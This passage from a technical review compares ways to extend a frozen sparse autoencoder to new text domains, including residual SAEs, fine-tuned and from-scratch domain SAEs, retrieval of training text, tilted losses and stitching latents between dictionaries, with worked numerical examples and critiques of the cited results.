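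The error is also a richer input in one respect. Engels and colleagues could typically predict only about half of the error's variance by applying a matrix to x. On the SAE they tested, applying a matrix to x̂ predicted half of what they had classed as nonlinear error. A linear encoder can therefore get information from the reconstruction that it can't extract directly from x.

With x as input, the added latents don't depend on the frozen SAE's output, so the two SAEs can run in parallel, and a monitor can compute a single added latent without running the rest. Stacking the two encoders and the two decoders also gives one ordinary SAE, provided each latent keeps its own threshold. With the error as input, only the decoders can be stacked. Gadgil and colleagues prove that adding the outputs of several SAEs is equivalent to concatenating their activations and decoder directions, but the encoders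 in their chain still have to run one after another.

No study seems to have compared the two inputs on a frozen SAE in a new domain.

### What boosting adds to the evidence

Gadgil and colleagues trained chains of eight SAEs on 800 million tokens of general text for each of three language models. They compared each chain with one expanded SAE that had as many latents as the whole chain and a similar L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the first SAE had an EV of 0.920, the expanded SAE reached 0.948 and the chain reached 0.995. The chain also had a higher EV than the expanded SAE on the other two models, but by smaller margins.

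The chain's latents were also more reproducible than the expanded SAE's. The researchers repeated the training five times and found, for each latent, the most similar decoder direction in the other runs. On Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity was 0.58 for both the chain and the first SAE, but only 0.27 for the expanded SAE. The chain and the expanded SAE scored almost the same, 0.814 and 0.805, on an automated test of how well descriptions predict a latent's behaviour.

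The later SAEs appear to learn more specific features. In Pythia-160M, the first SAE had a latent for general programming words, and the last had one for particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". This is desirable in an extension, but the researchers give only one such pair per model.

The practical benefits were smaller. When a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept, such as a news topic or a programming language, no method was consistently best across four tasks. In a second test, the researchers removed 20 gender-related latents from a classifier of professions. On a scale where 1 matches a classifier trained on unbiased data, the chain scored 0.066 for professors and nurses, and the expanded SAE scored 0.047. The chain scored higher on all four pairs of professions, but none of the methods removed much of the bias.

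These results support training on errors in general, but they are weaker evidence about SAE Boost. Unlike the expanded SAE, the chain trains in stages and encodes the remaining error afresh at each stage, so some of the improvement in EV may come from the repeated encoding. SAE Boost lacks this because its encoder takes x as input. The chain also trains and operates on the same kind of text. Gadgil and colleagues prove a bound on the chain's error, but only by assuming it reconstructs new activations about as well as its training data. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when the new activations are very different from the training data.

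They describe SAE Boost as a single round of boosting. A second residual SAE could be trained on the error left by the first, but this would increase the number of active latents. In their own chains, most measures began to level off by eight SAEs.

Two other designs train latents on some kind of remainder without freezing an existing dictionary. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses a Matryoshka SAE with five nested sets of latents, in which each set reduces the error left by the earlier ones. The early sets capture general information and the later ones finer details. But the sets train together, so the early latents can change as the later ones develop, whereas the latents of a frozen SAE must stay fixed.

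*ReSAE* (2026) predicts a layer's activations from another layer with an affine function (a matrix plus a constant), then trains a BatchTopK SAE on the prediction error. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the original variance than ordinary SAEs, but their decoder directions overlapped less. They also preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced the activations at several layers at once. Removing the predictable part before training can therefore produce a less redundant dictionary, though *ReSAE* removes a prediction from another layer rather than a frozen SAE's reconstruction.

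### Leaving out the output bias

Without an output bias, the residual SAE outputs exactly zero wherever no added latent fires. But when domain text shifts the average activation, some latent has to supply the mean error ē on nearly every token. With k = 5, a latent that is always on leaves an average of four active latents per token for everything else in the domain.

Such a latent has one advantage over a bias: its encoder can learn to detect the domain, so a "this is Russian" latent can fire throughout Russian text and stay off in English. The alternative is to subtract ē before training and add it back only on text known to belong to the domain. This leaves all five latents for sparser features, but something other than the SAE has to identify the domain.

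Boosting on general text doesn't have this problem, so each SAE in Gadgil and colleagues' chain has its own bias, and the biases add up. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) omits the bias for another reason. Its auxiliary loss trains inactive latents on the main reconstruction's error. The main reconstruction already includes the bias, so including the bias in the correction would count it twice.

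### Starting directions and dead latents

Shi and colleagues' survey describes a common way to initialize an SAE, which is to set each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. Each latent then responds to activations that point in the same direction as its output. This works less well when the input is x and the target is e. With a starting direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the worked example, the pre-activation on (3, 0, 2) is 3.4, but 1.8 of that comes from the first axis, which the frozen SAE already covers, so the latent initially responds more to old features than to the missing one.

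One version of Extended SAE initializes its new latents by copying the old ones most active on domain text. If both the encoder and decoder directions are copied, the reconstruction gets worse at first. In the example, a copy of the first latent adds (3, 0, 0) a second time, which raises the squared error from 4 to 13. Training has to undo this duplication before the latent can learn anything new. Koriagin and colleagues don't specify which directions they copied. On UN debates, random and copied initialization gave final results within half a point of EV of each other.

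The starting directions may still matter even when scores are similar. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs in which the encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights. In one of their comparisons, the best of these SAEs was 13.1% behind a fully trained one on EV but only 1.9% behind on detecting a concept with a classifier that used a single latent. A good score on single-latent detection is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions. It is easy to save an extension's starting directions and check how far each latent has moved from its own.

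Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, start new latents from the error itself. Their method first identifies "parent" and "child" latents, such as one for a broad topic and another for a subtopic. It then collects the errors on tokens where a child and all its parents are active and looks for a direction that keeps recurring. If an existing latent already matches that direction, the method reuses it. Otherwise it learns a new unit direction d and activation z by minimising

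mean [‖e − z d‖² + λz], with z ≥ 0.

For a fixed d, setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = max(0, d·e − λ/2). The latent therefore fires only when d·e exceeds λ/2. A larger λ makes it fire less often but also shrinks its activations, as an L1 penalty does.

Shen and colleagues then update the whole dictionary, so their method is not designed for frozen SAEs. But the matching test would be useful when extending a frozen SAE. If a recurring error direction matches an old latent, the problem is probably that latent's encoder or threshold, and a new latent would only duplicate its decoder direction.

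Some latents may stop firing during training, whatever their starting directions, and then get no further gradient from the main loss. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that, like the residual method, trains latents on the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues have the strongest inactive latents, usually 512 of them, reconstruct the current error, then multiply this loss by about 1/32 and add it to the main one. In a residual SAE with 1,024 latents, 512 would be half the dictionary, so the number probably needs to be smaller. Koriagin and colleagues don't report whether they used such a loss or how many of their added latents stopped firing.

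### Thresholds and silence on general text

BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of activations per batch, even if the text is unrelated to the domain. On a batch of 4,096 tokens with k = 5, it keeps the 20,480 strongest. If the residual SAE used this ranking on general text, it would still have five active latents per token on average, most of them irrelevant.

Converting to a fixed threshold θ in step 5 removes this requirement. Koriagin and colleagues compute each SAE's threshold on its own training data, which is general text for the frozen Qwen SAE and domain text for the residual SAE. If θ is 1 and the strongest activation among the added latents on a general-text token is 0.4, none of them fires. In their tests, the residual SAEs added about five active latents per token on domain text and at most one on general text.

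Separate thresholds for the two SAEs matter because the error is usually smaller than the activation, and a threshold suited to the old latents could turn off most of the new ones. A single θ for all the new latents still favours features that are strong when present. JumpReLU training would give each latent its own threshold.

Anyone with a sample of general text can also adjust θ after training. Raising it reduces false firings on general text but also removes some true firings on domain text. Plotting the mean of ‖ê‖² on general text against EV on domain text for several values of θ shows this tradeoff. No single threshold can fix a latent like the shortcut in the worked example, which fires as strongly on (3, 1, 0) as on domain text.

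Fixing that kind of latent requires a change to the training loss. Signe Talla, Grave and Jegou (2025), in *Neutral residues*, faced a similar problem when they extended language models to new domains by adding small blocks to the network. They designed the blocks to output almost nothing on the original domain. The equivalent for a residual SAE would be to train on both kinds of text with the loss

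mean over domain text of ‖e − ê‖² + μ · mean over general text of ‖ê‖².

On the activation (3, 1, 0), the penalty would be zero for the good latent in the example and 4μ for the shortcut, so training would now favour the good one. However, training would require general text, which SAE Boost does not need. Nobody seems to have tried this loss on an SAE extension.

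## Training a specialised autoencoder for the domain

One can train a separate SAE on domain text instead of extending a frozen one. The separate SAE learns to reconstruct the whole activation x, including the part that the frozen SAE already covers. It learns all of its directions from scratch and runs without the frozen SAE.

The new SAE can replace the frozen one or run beside it. Running both is harder than pairing the frozen SAE with a residual SAE, because the sum of their outputs doesn't reconstruct the activation. In the earlier example with x = (3, 0, 2), the frozen SAE outputs (3, 0, 0), and a perfect domain SAE would output (3, 0, 2). Their sum is (6, 0, 2), which counts the first axis twice. Anyone using both therefore has two descriptions of each activation and must decide which to trust on which text.

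### One name for two recipes

The name "specialised SAE" is ambiguous. In the 2024 forum post *Domain-specific SAEs*, it means a residual SAE. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, it means a general SAE with all its weights trained further on domain text. O'Neill and colleagues instead trained an SAE from scratch on the domain.

| Recipe | Starting weights | Training target | Old latents | Name in the source |
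|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual SAE | New | The frozen SAE's error | Unchanged | "Specialized SAE" in *Domain-specific SAEs* |
| Fine-tuned SAE | Copy of a general SAE | The whole activation | Can all change in the copy | "Specialized SAE" in *Decoding Dark Matter* |
| SAE trained from scratch | New | The whole activation | None | "Domain-specific SAE" in the paper by O'Neill and colleagues |

A claim that "specialised SAEs" preserve or damage a general dictionary means little until one knows the recipe.

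### Finding domain text from a small sample

Someone interested in a narrow subject may have only a few pages of text about it. *Decoding Dark Matter* uses this small sample, called the seed set, to search a large general corpus for similar text, then fine-tunes a general SAE on the retrieved text.

Text about the domain makes up only a small fraction of the general corpus. If a technical term makes up one token in a million of the corpus but one in 10,000 of the retrieved text, a latent for that term reduces the average loss 100 times as much on the retrieved text as on the general corpus.

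The researchers compared three ways to search:

- **BM25** ranks passages by the words they share with the seed set, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for length.
- **Dense retrieval** uses a neural network (here one called Contriever) to turn each passage into a vector, and ranks passages by their cosine similarity to the seed set. It can match passages that discuss the same subject in different words.
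- **TracIn reranking** estimates which passages would be most useful for training the SAE.

TracIn works with gradients. Let z be a candidate passage, s the seed set and η the size of a training step. Training on z moves the SAE's weights by −η∇L(z), so to a first approximation the loss on the seed set changes by

−η ∇L(z) · ∇L(s).

A large positive dot product means that training on z should also improve the reconstruction of the seed text. The score doesn't adjust for gradient size, so a passage that the SAE reconstructs very badly can rank high even if it is only loosely related to the domain. Gradients for a whole corpus take a lot of compute, so the researchers used BM25 or dense retrieval to reduce the corpus to 1% of its size before reranking.

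### The physics experiment

The main test used a general SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2B, trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Starting with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, the researchers retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They then fine-tuned the SAE for 1,000 steps, which at 4,096 tokens per step would cover less than a third of the retrieved text.

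For the baseline, they fine-tuned the same SAE on unselected text from OpenWebText, so extra training alone can't explain an advantage for the retrieved text. They repeated each run with eight sparsity penalties and three random seeds, and measured perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the model's original activations. One test set held 4.8 million tokens from physics papers, and another held 700,000 tokens of physics questions and explanations, to check whether the SAE had merely learned the format of papers.

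On the papers, every retrieval method beat the baseline at L0 values between 60 and 140. Reranked text gave the best results, dense retrieval was a close second, and BM25 was third. BM25 did poorly on the questions and explanations. Training repeatedly on the seed set alone had a similar weakness, improving results on papers but worsening them on questions. A second experiment used toxic language, with 4,072 seed tokens and 5.25 million retrieved tokens, and gave largely the same results.

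The researchers show these results as curves. They call the benefit of reranking marginal, so dense retrieval alone looks like the sensible default. They tested only on text from the target domain, so we don't know how much the fine-tuned SAEs lost on general text. Koriagin and colleagues found a substantial loss on general text when they fully fine-tuned an SAE.

The researchers tested whether the SAE had learned rare concepts by listing the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most strongly in the model's output. They counted a token as covered if it appeared on any list. At an L0 of 100, the SAE fine-tuned on densely retrieved text covered clearly more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the baseline, and many of these were physics terms. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote the word "neutrino" without firing wherever a text discusses neutrinos.

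### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed text

Retrieval makes the domain more common in the training text, but within the domain an ordinary loss still favours common concepts over rare ones. *Decoding Dark Matter* tries to correct this with a tilted loss. For a batch of N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, it is

L_tilted = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t L_i)].

The tilt t sets how much the worst examples count. Near t = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it shows the weight of each example's gradient:

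p_i = exp(t L_i) / Σ exp(t L_j).

Take two examples, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 2:

| Tilt t | Weight of the example with loss 1 | Weight of the example with loss 2 | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.86 |

The researchers used tilts of 500 and one billion. At 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight, so each batch may train the SAE on little more than the example with the highest loss. That example might contain a rare concept, but it might also be a line of garbled text or a token with an unusually large activation, and the loss does not distinguish between these cases.

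On physics papers, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by SAEs fine-tuned with the tilted loss. But the researchers rescaled each SAE's curve to end at 100%, so the comparison shows the mix of common and rare tokens, not how many were covered. Perplexity was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning only at an L0 of 85 to 100 on physics and 100 to 140 on toxic language.

The tilted SAEs had latents that were easier to describe. In an automated test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, descriptions of these latents predicted their behaviour best. Ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved text did not improve on the baseline. The researchers think that tilting produces broader latents, which are simpler to explain. If so, the method has a drawback for anyone who wants a separate latent for each narrow concept.

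They also argue mathematically that tilting shortens the description of the data, but their numerical example contains an error. The example has 900 common items and 100 rare ones. Tilting raises a latent's firing probability from 0.10 to 0.12 on the common items and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 on the rare ones. The first change adds 0.060 bits per common item, not the 0.031 they give. With the correct value, tilting lengthens the description by about 1.2 bits per latent instead of shortening it by 25.2. The general condition they derive still holds, but the example does not meet it.

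### Removing gender from a classifier

The researchers also tested fine-tuned SAEs on a practical task using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses using the activations of Pythia-70M. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed there by detecting gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier scored 61.9% overall on this balanced set, but only 24.4% on the group where it did worst.

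To correct it, the researchers used SHIFT, a method from Marks, Rager and colleagues that identifies the latents influencing a classifier and sets to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. The researchers replaced the person's judgement with an automatic ranking, selecting up to 200 latents by their effect on predicting gender in balanced data.

The general SAEs covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each had 32,768 latents and had trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. For the specialised versions, the researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile, and fine-tuned every SAE on them. They also cut the general SAEs down to their first 4,096 latents, to imitate a dictionary with many gaps, and fine-tuned those. Accuracies on the balanced set were as follows, in percent:

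| SAEs used | Overall | Worst group | Overall after retraining | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | 80.5 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned after cutting down | 89.6 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 88.5 |

Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%, the 12.5-point gain that the paper highlights. Retraining the classifier on the original biased data after removing the latents reduced the gain to half a point. With the SAEs that the researchers had cut down by deleting latents, the gain was about 30 points with or without this retraining. This is some evidence that fine-tuning helps most when the original dictionary has large gaps, though the gaps here were artificial.

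The baseline is also weaker than in the physics experiment, because the general SAEs received no extra training. Fine-tuning them on random text from the Pile might have produced part of the gain, particularly for the cut-down SAEs. At an activation threshold of 0.01, the fine-tuned SAEs had 908 active latents and the general ones had 602. The researchers attribute the improvement to the additional latents, but it is impossible to tell from the count alone whether the SAEs learned new domain features or just became less sparse.

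A more basic objection is that the task doesn't need SAEs. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a classifier trained on the same kind of biased data with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. Its accuracy on the worst group was 89.2%, almost exactly the same as SHIFT with retraining. The classifier used an earlier layer of Pythia-70M than SHIFT did, and deleting the words worked less well at SHIFT's layer. Deleting words also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, but so did ranking latents by their effect on predicting gender. Since the bias comes largely from common words such as "she", removing it is weak evidence that fine-tuning captured rare concepts.

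### SAEs trained only on medical text

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on layer 20 activations from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The largest SAE had just over a million (2²⁰) latents. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs on medical text.

The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance across the L0 values tested, and replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less. In automated tests, descriptions of the medical SAEs' latents also predicted the latents' behaviour better. The paper also mentions more precise steering in its discussion but contains no steering results.

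The choice of text may have inflated these gains. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of multiple-choice entrance exams, and the researchers converted all the sources to a uniform format. The medical SAEs could learn that format during training, an advantage Gemma Scope didn't have. The researchers also don't describe a held-out test set, so the evaluation may have included questions used to train the medical SAEs. Performance could be quite different on clinical notes or research articles.

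The medical SAEs also left less linear error (the part that a matrix can predict from the activation) than Gemma Scope did, but the paper shows this comparison only in a graph, without exact values. In *Why mechanistic interpretability needs a paradigm inversion*, an essay on their company's site, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) put the linear share of the error at up to 70–80% for SAEs trained on broad text, but give no matching figure for the medical ones.

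Their account of the remaining, nonlinear error is inconsistent. They describe it as smaller for the medical SAEs, yet also report a higher value on a measure of nonlinear error as a share of the activation's total variance, which means more nonlinear error. Total error can still fall when nonlinear error rises. Suppose Gemma Scope leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a matrix can predict three quarters of that, while a medical SAE leaves 15% unexplained and a matrix can predict 40% of that. The linear part then falls from 22.5% of the variance to 6%, and the nonlinear part rises from 7.5% to 9%.

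On this reading, training on medical text mainly removes linear error, which is also the error that added latents would most plausibly remove. The experiment therefore supports learning the domain's missing directions, but it doesn't show that a separate SAE is a better way to learn them. To show that, O'Neill and colleagues would have had to compare their SAEs with Gemma Scope plus a residual SAE trained on the same questions.

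### The costs of a separate dictionary

A separate SAE has to use part of its dictionary for features that the frozen SAE already represents. O'Neill and colleagues present ten example latents from their medical SAEs, including one that responds to negation and another that responds to conjunctions and prepositions that introduce exceptions. Medical text contains these as often as any other writing, so an SAE trained on it has to learn them again. Nobody seems to have measured what share of a domain SAE's dictionary goes to general features.

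New latents also need new labels. A specialised SAE with 16,384 latents has 16 times as many to label or recheck as a residual SAE with 1,024. Automatic labelling is affordable on this scale, since the automated interpretability tests in *Decoding Dark Matter* cost less than $1,000 in total, but O'Neill and colleagues limited their tests to 1,000 latents to save computation. Choosing new thresholds for monitors and retracing circuits would take additional work, and no study has estimated how much.

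Without a shared index, latents are harder to match when an SAE is trained from scratch. O'Neill and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs to maximise their total cosine similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. Most latents with a close match in one comparison also had a close match in the other, but some were paired with a different latent in each. There is no clear way to transfer a label for those latents.

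A fine-tuned copy keeps the original SAE's latent numbering, even for latents whose meaning has changed. *Domain-specific SAEs* found that fine-tuning barely changed the encoders, so most old labels might still be correct, but in that case the copy also has few new concepts to label. Anyone reusing old labels can run both SAEs on the same text and check whether each latent's activations still agree. Even when a label is still correct, a small change in a latent's activation can take it across a monitor's alarm threshold.

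This work has to be repeated for every new domain, and it isn't obvious where one domain ends. In their essay, O'Neill and colleagues ask whether "medicine" is narrow enough or whether cardiology and oncology need SAEs of their own. They leave this open, along with how features from different domains would combine. For example, text about a disputed medical insurance claim contains both legal and clinical language. An analyst with separate legal and medical SAEs would have two descriptions of the same activations and no common set of latents.

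A separate SAE is still a reasonable choice when nothing depends on the old one. A hospital studying how a model answers clinical questions may have no labels or monitors that rely on an existing SAE, and may never need to analyse non-clinical text. Training also requires little compute and data. The physics experiments took under 12 hours on four A6000 graphics cards, and the medical SAEs used about a twentieth as much text as each of Koriagin and colleagues' residual SAEs.

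It can also make sense to train a specialised SAE for exploration while keeping the frozen SAE for established monitors and circuits. The specialised SAE may reveal concepts worth tracking, and its explained variance on held-out domain text is a useful benchmark for an extension with a similar L0. If only a few of its latents prove valuable, one can try copying just those into the frozen SAE.

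## Stitching latents from another autoencoder into the frozen one

A latent can be copied unchanged from one SAE into another if both belong to the same layer of the same model. It consists of an encoder direction, a bias, a decoder direction, and sometimes a threshold, all of which refer to the same activation space in both SAEs. Bussmann and Leask first used such copies in a 2024 forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, to find out what larger SAEs learn that smaller ones don't. They and several colleagues then expanded the work into the paper on canonical units.

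### The operation

Call the second SAE the donor, and write g_j(x), v_j and b′ for its activations, decoder directions and decoder bias. If A is the set of old latents kept and B the set of donor latents copied in, Leask and colleagues define the stitched reconstruction as

x̂_stitched = α b_dec + (1 − α) b′ + Σ f_i(x) w_i + Σ g_j(x) v_j, with i in A and j in B,

α = |A| / (|A| + |B|).

The weight α mixes the two biases in proportion to the number of latents from each SAE. With 32,768 old latents and 1,024 copied ones, the donor's bias gets a weight of about 3%. Mixing the biases was harmless in the GPT-2 experiments, where the decoder biases of different SAEs had cosine similarities of at least 0.997 and exchanging them hardly affected the reconstruction. But those SAEs were all trained on the same web text. A donor trained on Russian could have a very different bias, which would alter the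 reconstruction of English text too.

A strictly frozen extension therefore has to keep the old bias, which means setting α to 1. Bussmann and Leask already write it this way when they insert a single latent:

x̂(x) + g_j(x) v_j.

The donor's bias, b′, can still matter inside the encoder. These SAEs subtract it from x before computing activations, so a copied latent needs the same subtraction or an encoder bias adjusted to have the same effect. The latent also needs a fixed threshold. If the donor SAE still ranks its latents against each other, the latent's activation depends on others that were not copied.

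### When an insertion helps

Leask and colleagues sort donor latents by whether inserting them lowers or raises the squared error. A **novel latent** lowers it by supplying something the target SAE lacks. A **reconstruction latent** raises it because the target SAE already represents the same thing and now represents it twice.

The frozen SAE in the earlier example, with latents along the first two axes, reconstructs x = (3, 0, 2) as (3, 0, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a donor latent with direction (0, 0, 1) and activation 2 reduces the error to 0.

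Suppose a donor latent's encoder and decoder directions are both (0.8, 0, 0.6). It fires on x with strength 3.6 and outputs (2.88, 0, 2.16). This is almost exactly x, so in the donor SAE the latent could reconstruct the token nearly alone, with a squared error of 0.04. But adding it to the frozen SAE brings the total output to (5.88, 0, 2.16) and raises the squared error from 4 to 8.32.

The general condition is short. If v_j has unit length, inserting latent j changes the mean squared error by

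Δ_j = mean [g_j² − 2 g_j (v_j · e)].

On a single token, the insertion helps if v_j · e is more than half of g_j, meaning that the frozen reconstruction is missing more than half of what the latent adds along its direction. The harmful latent above fails this condition because v · e is 1.2 and half the activation is 1.8.

### Predicting the effect from cosine similarity

Leask and colleagues sort latents with a rule that needs only the decoder weights, so it takes less compute than sorting by Δ_j. For each donor latent, they compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the target SAE, and take the highest value. If that value is below a threshold θ, they count the latent as novel. They set θ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after looking at the data.

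Bussmann and Leask tested the GPT-2 threshold by inserting each latent of an SAE with 1,536 latents, one at a time, into an SAE with 768:

| Highest cosine similarity to an old latent | Insertion lowers the error | Insertion raises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Of the latents the rule classifies as novel, 96% lower the error. But the rule also rejects 281 of the 909 latents that lower the error, or 31%.

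They call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a simple calculation suggests a value near it. Suppose the frozen SAE approximates a feature with direction v using one old latent whose direction has cosine similarity c with v. At its best strength, the old latent supplies a share c² of the feature along v, leaving 1 − c² missing. A donor latent that adds the feature at full strength helps only if more than half is missing, so c must be below 1/√2, or about 0.707.

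The rule can fail when several old latents together reproduce a donor direction, because it uses only the similarity to the closest one. If a donor direction is an equal mix of three orthogonal old directions, its cosine similarity with each is 0.577, so it counts as novel even though the old latents can already reproduce it completely. Such mixtures seem to occur. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

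This may also be why the Gemma Scope threshold is lower. If four orthogonal old latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with a donor direction, together they can supply 64% of it, and inserting the donor latent would do harm. Larger dictionaries allow more such combinations. Leask and colleagues tested only one Gemma Scope pair, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and don't explain the difference in thresholds.

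The cosine rule is mostly unnecessary for a frozen SAE, because measuring the effect of inserting a single latent takes little computation. Leask and colleagues adopted the rule because trying every combination of latents would take too much. The frozen SAE's error e on each token never changes, so one pass over a text sample is enough to compute Δ_j for every donor latent, adding g_j² − 2 g_j (v_j · e) to a running total whenever latent j fires. Computing Δ_j on domain text shows which latents are worth inserting for that domain, and the mean of g_j² on general text shows how much each would disturb the old reconstruction.

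What Δ_j leaves out is the effect of inserted latents on each other. Inserting latents j and k together changes the error by

Δ_j + Δ_k + 2 mean [g_j g_k (v_j · v_k)].

The last term is positive when the two latents fire together and point in similar directions. Either of two donor latents with direction (0, 0, 1) would cut the squared error in the example from 4 to 0 on its own, but adding both would overshoot and leave it at 4. A sensible procedure is to insert the best latent and recompute the error before choosing the next.

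### Moving from a small SAE to a large one

The main experiments used eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each was twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. All trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. Mean squared error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

One latent in the 1,536-latent SAE fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent SAE fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. If the smaller SAE lacks this feature, it should reconstruct activations especially badly where the phrase occurs. Its squared error is 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" latent fires than on text where it doesn't, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. The pattern was similar on average across the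 657 latents that the cosine rule classed as novel.

Inserting all 657 latents into the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE has about 18% lower error than the smaller one, so insertion alone achieved roughly half of the possible improvement. But it also raised L0 from 35 to 53, whereas the larger SAE gets the full improvement with an L0 of 39.5.

Leask and colleagues get the rest by swapping latents. They link an old latent to a donor latent whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then replace all the old latents in each connected group with all the donor latents in it. Groups are necessary because the matches are often not one-to-one. A small SAE might have separate latents for "blue" and "square" where a large one has a single latent for blue squares, so swapping in that latent means removing both old ones.

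In the numerical example, swapping out (1, 0, 0) for the donor latent (0.8, 0, 0.6) would cut the squared error on x from 4 to 0.04, whereas inserting it doubled the error. On real activations, the gain is mostly in sparsity. A typical swap lowers L0 and slightly raises the squared error, but swaps improve reconstruction on average, presumably because a few reduce the error a lot. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288, through each size in between, by first inserting the novel latents and then swapping the groups. The same procedure worked for the Gemma Scope pair.

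Someone who must keep the old latents can use only the first step, because every swap deletes some of them. Reconstruction latents make up 57% of the larger SAE in the GPT-2 pair, and only a minority of them lower the error when added without a swap.

### Other ways to avoid counting twice

Bussmann and Leask also tried insertion without swaps on a larger scale. Starting from the 768-latent SAE, they went through the larger SAEs in order of size and added every latent whose cosine similarity to each latent already in the hybrid was below 0.7. They called the result Frankenstein's SAE. A version with 40,214 latents had a lower squared error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

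Much of that advantage comes from using more latents per token. A hybrid with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. A reader who had worked on training SAEs objected that lower error means little unless the SAEs are compared at the same L0. The researchers agreed that stitching was probably not a good way to improve the trade-off between error and L0, but argued that the hybrids' latents should remain as interpretable as before because the copied encoders fire on exactly the same text.

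The hybrids' decoders also needed further training on 100 million tokens. Without it, performance began to degrade as latents from more SAEs were added, because directions with cosine similarities of up to 0.7 still overlap, and the overlaps add up. This training is not an option for a frozen SAE, because retraining the whole decoder changes what the old latents contribute.

Averaging has the same problem. Gadgil and colleagues combine SAEs trained from different random starts by averaging their outputs, which avoids counting anything twice. In the example, the average of the frozen output (3, 0, 0) and the donor's (2.88, 0, 2.16) is (2.94, 0, 1.08), with a squared error of about 0.85. But every old latent then contributes half as much as before. Folding the weights into the activations, as they do, also halves each old latent's recorded activation, so a monitor with a fixed alarm level would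 have to change.

One remedy is to retrain only the decoder directions of the inserted latents, with the frozen SAE's error as the target, which leaves the old latents unchanged. For the harmful latent in the example, the best new decoder direction on x is (0, 0, 0.56), which makes the reconstruction exact. However, its encoder would still respond to the first axis, so the latent would also fire on general text such as (3, 1, 0), like the shortcut latent described earlier. The method is now a residual SAE with encoders taken from another autoencoder, and the natural next step would be to train those encoders too.

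### Unmatched latents and random starts

A donor latent with no close match in the frozen SAE may represent a feature that the frozen SAE missed, or it may be an accident of training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them in Pythia-160M, and two with about 131,000 latents shared 30% in Llama 3 8B.

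These figures are far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for two GPT-2 SAEs of equal size. The training method partly explains the gap, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, as the GPT-2 ones were, than between TopK SAEs. They found less overlap between larger dictionaries too. Stitching between modern SAEs will therefore probably turn up many unmatched latents, even if the donor learned nothing new from being trained on different text. The Gemma Scope test is little help here, because all the SAEs in that suite reportedly started from the same random seed.

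A latent with no counterpart in the other SAE may still be useful. Paulo and Belrose found many such latents that were easy to describe, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A second SAE trained on general text can therefore also supply missing features, which makes it a useful control. If its latents reduce the frozen SAE's error on chemistry text as much as a chemistry SAE's latents do, the domain training contributed little.

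### Latents from a fine-tuned copy

Leask and colleagues used general text throughout, and their donors differed from the target SAE mainly in size. Koriagin and colleagues adapted stitching to new domains as a baseline for SAE Boost:

1. Copy the frozen SAE and fine-tune all of the copy's weights on a billion tokens of domain text.
2. Compare each latent in the copy with the original of the same number by cosine similarity.
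3. Select the 1,024 latents that changed the most.
4. Insert them into the original SAE.

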